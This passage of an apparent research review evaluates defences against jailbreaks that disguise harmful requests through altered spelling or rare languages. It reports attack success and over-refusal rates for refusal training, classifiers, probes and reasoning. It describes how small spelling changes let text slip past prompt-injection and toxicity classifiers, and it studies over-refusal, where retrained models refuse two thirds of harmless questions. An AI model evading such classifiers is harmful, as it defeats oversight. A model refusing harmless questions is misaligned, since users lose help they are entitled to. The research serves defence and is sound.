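Over all 200 requests, Mistral's ASR was 58.5% with SmoothLLM and 35.0% without it, but the two figures measure different things, so they don't show that the defence increased harmful replies. The 58.5% includes all 96 plain requests that Mistral had not refused, whether or not its replies were harmful, plus 21 successes among the other 104. The 35.0% counts only replies that a grader judged partly or fully harmful.

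### Training on broken-up requests

If refusal fails because safety data contains no broken-up requests, adding some should help. Li and colleagues tested this by training 55 versions of the five models with two methods. Supervised training used harmful requests paired with refusals. Preference training paired each request with both a refusal and a harmful answer, and taught the model to favour the refusal. For many versions, they altered half of the harmful training requests in the same kinds of ways as the attack did.

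They then attacked each version with up to 200 altered forms of each of 200 harmful requests. To measure over-refusal, they asked 250 harmless questions that can sound dangerous, such as how to kill a computer process. The table compares the original models with versions that had the same large amount of training, which included broken-up requests.

| Model | ASR, original (%) | ASR, preference (%) | ASR, supervised (%) | Over-refusal, original (%) | Over-refusal, preference (%) | Over-refusal, supervised (%) |
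|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 37.0 | 35.5 | 6.0 | 7.2 | 7.2 | 66.8 |
| Mistral 7B | 35.0 | 28.0 | 30.5 | 11.2 | 10.8 | 30.4 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 14.0 | 18.0 | 1.5 | 6.0 | 5.6 | 66.8 |
| Qwen 3 4B | 8.5 | 11.0 | 7.5 | 8.0 | 8.0 | 13.6 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 8.0 | 11.0 | 8.5 | 4.4 | 3.6 | 32.4 |

Supervised training nearly eliminated harmful answers from Llama and Gemma, but both models then refused two thirds of the harmless questions. Mistral's ASR fell by only 4.5 points, less than the 10 points Li and colleagues consider meaningful given how much graders disagree, yet they count it as a third success. The three models' ratings for general helpfulness also fell by 0.4 to 0.75 points on a scale from 1 to 10.

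With less training, the model refused fewer harmless questions but was also less resistant to attack. A version of Llama with a fifth as much supervised training refused 8.4% of the harmless questions, close to the original 7.2%, but its ASR was still 29.5%.

Preference training barely changed over-refusal, but it did not reliably lower the ASR. The largest drop was 7 points, on Mistral. When Li and colleagues repeated that training four times on a smaller dataset, changing only the random seed, the ASR was 20%, 22%, 25% and 37%. Six further runs on Llama with more data gave 35 to 42%, around its original 37%. Three runs on Qwen 2.5 gave 9 to 16.5%, all above its original 8%.

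The choice of training replies also matters. In a pilot, Li and colleagues trained models on the preferred replies from 30,000 examples in a public safety dataset. The models refused only 8 to 17% of harmful requests, because the preferred reply was often just the less harmful of two answers.

Fine-tuning for all these versions trained only a small set of added parameters, so the results don't rule out a selective repair through fuller training.

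### A paired test of harmful and harmless requests

A lower ASR could mean that a model has learned to recognise broken-up harmful requests, or that it now refuses almost anything. To tell these apart, Li and colleagues ran their space-adding program on 50 harmful requests and 50 harmless ones. In each set, they took the requests whose logit gap favoured refusal and measured how often adding spaces flipped the gap towards compliance.

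A selective repair should make the gap harder to flip for harmful requests but leave it about as easy to flip as before for harmless ones. If it becomes harder to flip for both, the training has strengthened refusal in general. The table gives the results for the supervised versions described above.

| Model | Harmful flipped, before (%) | Harmful flipped, after (%) | Harmless flipped, before (%) | Harmless flipped, after (%) |
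|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 65.3 | 10.0 | 68.4 | 0.0 |
| Mistral 7B | 94.0 | 22.0 | 95.5 | 4.0 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 100.0 | 6.0 | 100.0 | 13.3 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 68.8 | 36.0 | 76.9 | 44.0 |
| Qwen 3 4B | 78.7 | 55.1 | 63.6 | 66.7 |

On Llama, Mistral and Gemma, harmless requests became about as hard to flip as harmful ones. Only Qwen 3 shows the pattern of a selective repair, and the evidence is weak because its attack success rate fell by just one point and the 95% interval for its change on harmless requests runs from −23 to +31 points.

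The broken-up examples may have contributed little. Li and colleagues gave another version of Llama the same amount of supervised training, using only unaltered requests. This version refused 67.6% of the harmless questions, and the share of harmful requests for which added spaces could flip its response fell by 49 percentage points, compared with 55 for the version trained on broken-up requests. Most of the change in Llama therefore seems to come from training on so many refusals, whether or not the requests were broken up.

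Li and colleagues call the paired test a candidate that others still need to validate. One weakness is that it uses only the harmless requests that a model already leans towards refusing, which can be very few (two, in a test with an added safety filter).

### Refusal training in more languages

Adding refusals in more languages is the natural-language equivalent of adding broken-up requests. Krasnodębska, Kusa and Lipani (2026), in *Multilingual Refusal Alignment for Safer Large Language Models*, started with two Llama 3.1 models that other developers had altered to remove their refusals. They gave the models preference training in different sets of European languages, then tested them on 1,400 harmful requests in each of 12 languages.

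| Training data | Examples | Average ASR, 8B model (%) | Average ASR, 70B model (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 59.38 | 67.93 |
| English only | 2,889 | 2.52 | 5.12 |
| Six high-resource languages | 17,334 | 3.20 | 2.89 |
| Eleven languages, without English | 31,779 | 2.13 | 2.01 |
| All twelve languages | 34,668 | 3.52 | 0.47 |

English training alone restored most refusals in every language. On the larger model, however, attacks still succeeded 19.8% of the time in Slovenian and 13.5% in Slovak. Training in all twelve languages cut these rates to 1.5% and 0.7%. The smaller model showed no such benefit, although the paper says the twelve-language data gave the lowest attack success rate for both models.

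The twelve-language set's advantage on the larger model may come partly from its size, because it had 12 times as many examples as the English set. The grading may also overstate the results, because the two classifiers that helped select the training replies also graded the finished models, with GPT-4o mini settling disagreements.

The main side effect was replies in the wrong language. After English-only training, the share of the 8B model's replies in the language of the question dropped by nearly 40% in German, Czech, Slovak and Slovenian, but the 70B model still answered in the right language almost every time. Training in all twelve languages lowered both models' general knowledge scores by about 0.3 points out of 100. Grammatical correctness usually declined too, most of all in the lower-resource languages. These checks would detect a model that refused everything, but not one that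 refused harmless questions about sensitive subjects.

Even the rarest of the twelve languages, such as Latvian, have far more text online than isiZulu, so the results may not extend to the languages in which models fail most often. More encouragingly, Neuwinger and colleagues found that safety training carried over to languages it did not include, but their finding also concerns natural languages.

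Translating requests into English before the model sees them would avoid the need to train it in every language. When Krasnodębska and colleagues translated ordinary tasks into English and the replies back again, the 8B model's writing in lower-resource languages improved, but they measured quality rather than refusal. This approach also needs translation software, which would not exist for a newly invented language.

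### Separate classifiers

A classifier can check a request before it reaches the model. Li and colleagues placed Llama Guard 3, an open classifier with 8 billion parameters, in front of two models. It cut the ASR from 37% to 10% on Llama and from 35% to 7% on Mistral. Over-refusal rose by 0.8 points for each model, or two more of the 250 harmless questions. This was the best trade-off in the study, but it requires running a second model about as large as the first.

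Adding an instruction to behave safely needs no second model, but it was less precise. It lowered Llama's ASR to 11% and raised over-refusal from 7.2% to 25.6%. Standing instructions appear to cause much less over-refusal on newer models. With the instructions used on Anthropic's own website, Claude Fable 5.1 gave about 90% fewer harmful replies than through direct access, and over-refusal stayed below 1%. The two increases in over-refusal are not directly comparable, because Anthropic's harmless requests may have been easier to recognise as harmless.

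Classifiers have tokenisers too, and altered text can also mislead them. In *TokenBreak*, Schulz, Yeung and Evans (2025) made small spelling changes to text that nine classifiers had correctly flagged. The classifiers looked for spam, toxic comments or prompt injection (text that tries to override a model's instructions). The table shows how often the changes stopped a classifier from flagging the text.

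| Classifier's tokeniser | Prompt injection (%) | Spam (%) | Toxic comments (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| WordPiece | 11.9 | 78.9 | 76.1 |
| Byte-pair encoding | 2.1 | 4.3 | 25.3 |
| Unigram | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

A Unigram tokeniser compares possible splits of a word and picks the most probable, so it can still find a familiar word inside an altered one. The other two types build or match pieces in a fixed order, and a small change can split the familiar word.

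The classifiers also differed in design and training, so the table alone doesn't prove that the tokeniser was responsible. Schulz and colleagues got better evidence from a second experiment, in which they kept the six vulnerable classifiers the same but had a Unigram tokeniser split the text first. The average success rate of the changes fell from 33.1% to 12.6%.

Choosing a classifier for its tokeniser alone would be a mistake. The Unigram classifier for prompt injection resisted every change, but it had caught only 35.6% of the original attacks, while the byte-pair encoding classifier had caught 62.2%. An attack that gets past a classifier must also get the language model to comply. In one published example, the altered request got past the classifier but the model refused it. Schulz and colleagues did not test Llama Guard 3, so their figures don't show how vulnerable it is to similar changes.

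A classifier can also read the model's internal states instead of the text. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) combines simple classifiers of this kind, called probes, with a small external classifier. On conversations about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear topics, the combination could be more robust than the small classifier alone with a hundredth of the computation. The probes help because a probe and an external classifier make the same mistakes less often than two external classifiers do.

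Probes look promising for detecting disguised requests because models often represent a request as harmful even when they fail to refuse it. Aziz and colleagues found this in rare languages, and Aswal and Jaiswal found it in misspelt text. A probe could act on that representation directly. It could not help with a language the model doesn't understand, but the model would then be unlikely to give a useful answer.

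*Constitutional Classifiers++* set its systems to refuse 0.1% of ordinary conversations. Ordinary conversations give a more realistic measure of the burden on users than questions chosen to sound dangerous. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* reports that classifiers intervene in fewer than 5% of sessions with Fable 5, a commercial model, and acknowledges that some of the blocked requests are harmless. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports that Fable 5.2 had about 55% fewer blocks than Fable 5.1 in early testing, while Anthropic considers its safeguards equally robust. A blocked user still gets an answer from another Claude model, which makes a mistaken block less disruptive.

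### Reasoning before answering

Many newer models can write out their reasoning before they reply, which may help them interpret disguised requests. When Li and colleagues turned this on for Qwen 3 4B, the attack success rate for altered requests fell from 5.5% (11 of 200) to 1.5% (3 of 200). A rough 95% interval for the drop is 0.4 to 7.6 percentage points, so the benefit could be small.

The model's written reasoning is consistent with this explanation. In published examples, the model spelt out the broken-up word correctly, identified the request as dangerous and refused. Without reasoning, it had treated the same requests as typing errors or responded that they were unclear. Li and colleagues analysed 154 reasoning texts, and 99% of the refusals among them discussed safety explicitly.

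Not every model benefited. Li and colleagues told Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B, which have no built-in reasoning feature, to analyse each of 50 altered requests before replying. Mistral's refusals rose from 36% to 62%, but Llama's went from 70% to 64%, a difference of three requests that could easily be chance. Mistral may have recognised more of the requests, or the instruction may have made it more cautious about everything. Repeating the test with harmless requests would help show which explanation is right.

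Reasoning could make a model more or less safe when it is prompted in a constructed language. Marmonier and colleagues found that reasoning sometimes improved GPT-4o mini's translations of invented languages. Better understanding helps a model recognise a harmful request, but it also helps the model answer it.

For a strict model, the ASR is roughly the chance of understanding (u) times the share of refusals removed (r). If u is 0.5 and r is 0.4, the ASR is 20%. If reasoning raises u to 0.9 and lowers r to 0.1, the ASR falls to 9%, but if it raises u and leaves r unchanged, the ASR rises to 36%. Li and colleagues' result for Qwen 3 therefore may not hold for invented languages.

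Reasoning also makes replies slower and more expensive. Some developers have already accepted this cost. Claude Fable 5.1, for example, always reasons before replying.

### Evidence from current models

Developers' reports contain little about unfamiliar text. The harmful requests in Anthropic's September 2026 system card for Fable 5.1 were in Arabic, English, French, Hindi, Korean, Mandarin Chinese and Russian, all widely used languages. The card gives one combined rate for all seven. Through direct access, 5.33% of replies were harmful. If each language had the same number of requests, that could mean about 5% in every language, or about 37% in one and none in the rest.

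Large differences of that kind seem unlikely. *Section 8*, an online summary of the system card for Anthropic's earlier Mythos Preview model, reports minimal differences between the seven languages. But low rates in Hindi or Korean do not show how a model responds in a rarer language such as Yoruba, or in an invented one.

The Fable 5.1 card also reports attacks on the model with its classifiers switched on. Gray Swan, a security company, ran an automated attacker on 100 harmful queries and 100 that could serve good or bad ends. It obtained useful information for two queries, both from the second group, which suggests that the model and classifiers together are hard to get past. Anthropic describes the attacker's strategies as diverse but does not give separate results for encoded text, so the test does not show how much disguised spelling or language contributes to the remaining risk.

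Failure-First's *Report 315* tested altered spelling directly on three large models and recorded no successes in 15 attempts after correcting labelling errors. It concludes that safety training has largely dealt with changes to individual characters. That is more than 15 attempts can establish. If the true success rate is p, the chance of seeing no successes is

(1 − p)^15

The probability of seeing no successes falls to 2.5% when the true success rate, p, is about 0.22, so the upper end of the 95% interval is about 22%. Even with a true rate of 10%, a test of this size would produce no successes about a fifth of the time.

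The attempts also used a single request of low to medium harm, which makes them less informative than 15 different requests would have been. Attacks that manipulated the structure of the instructions succeeded in 14 of 18 attempts on the same models, so the zero successes here do not simply reflect models that refuse everything.

*Special-Character Adversarial Attacks on Open-Source Language Models* (2025) found that seven smaller open models, with 3.8 to 32 billion parameters, were still vulnerable to altered characters. Larger models may be less vulnerable because they recognise altered words more reliably, had more safety training, or both. Testing the same altered requests on several sizes of one model family, with a plain-English baseline for each, would show whether size itself makes a difference.
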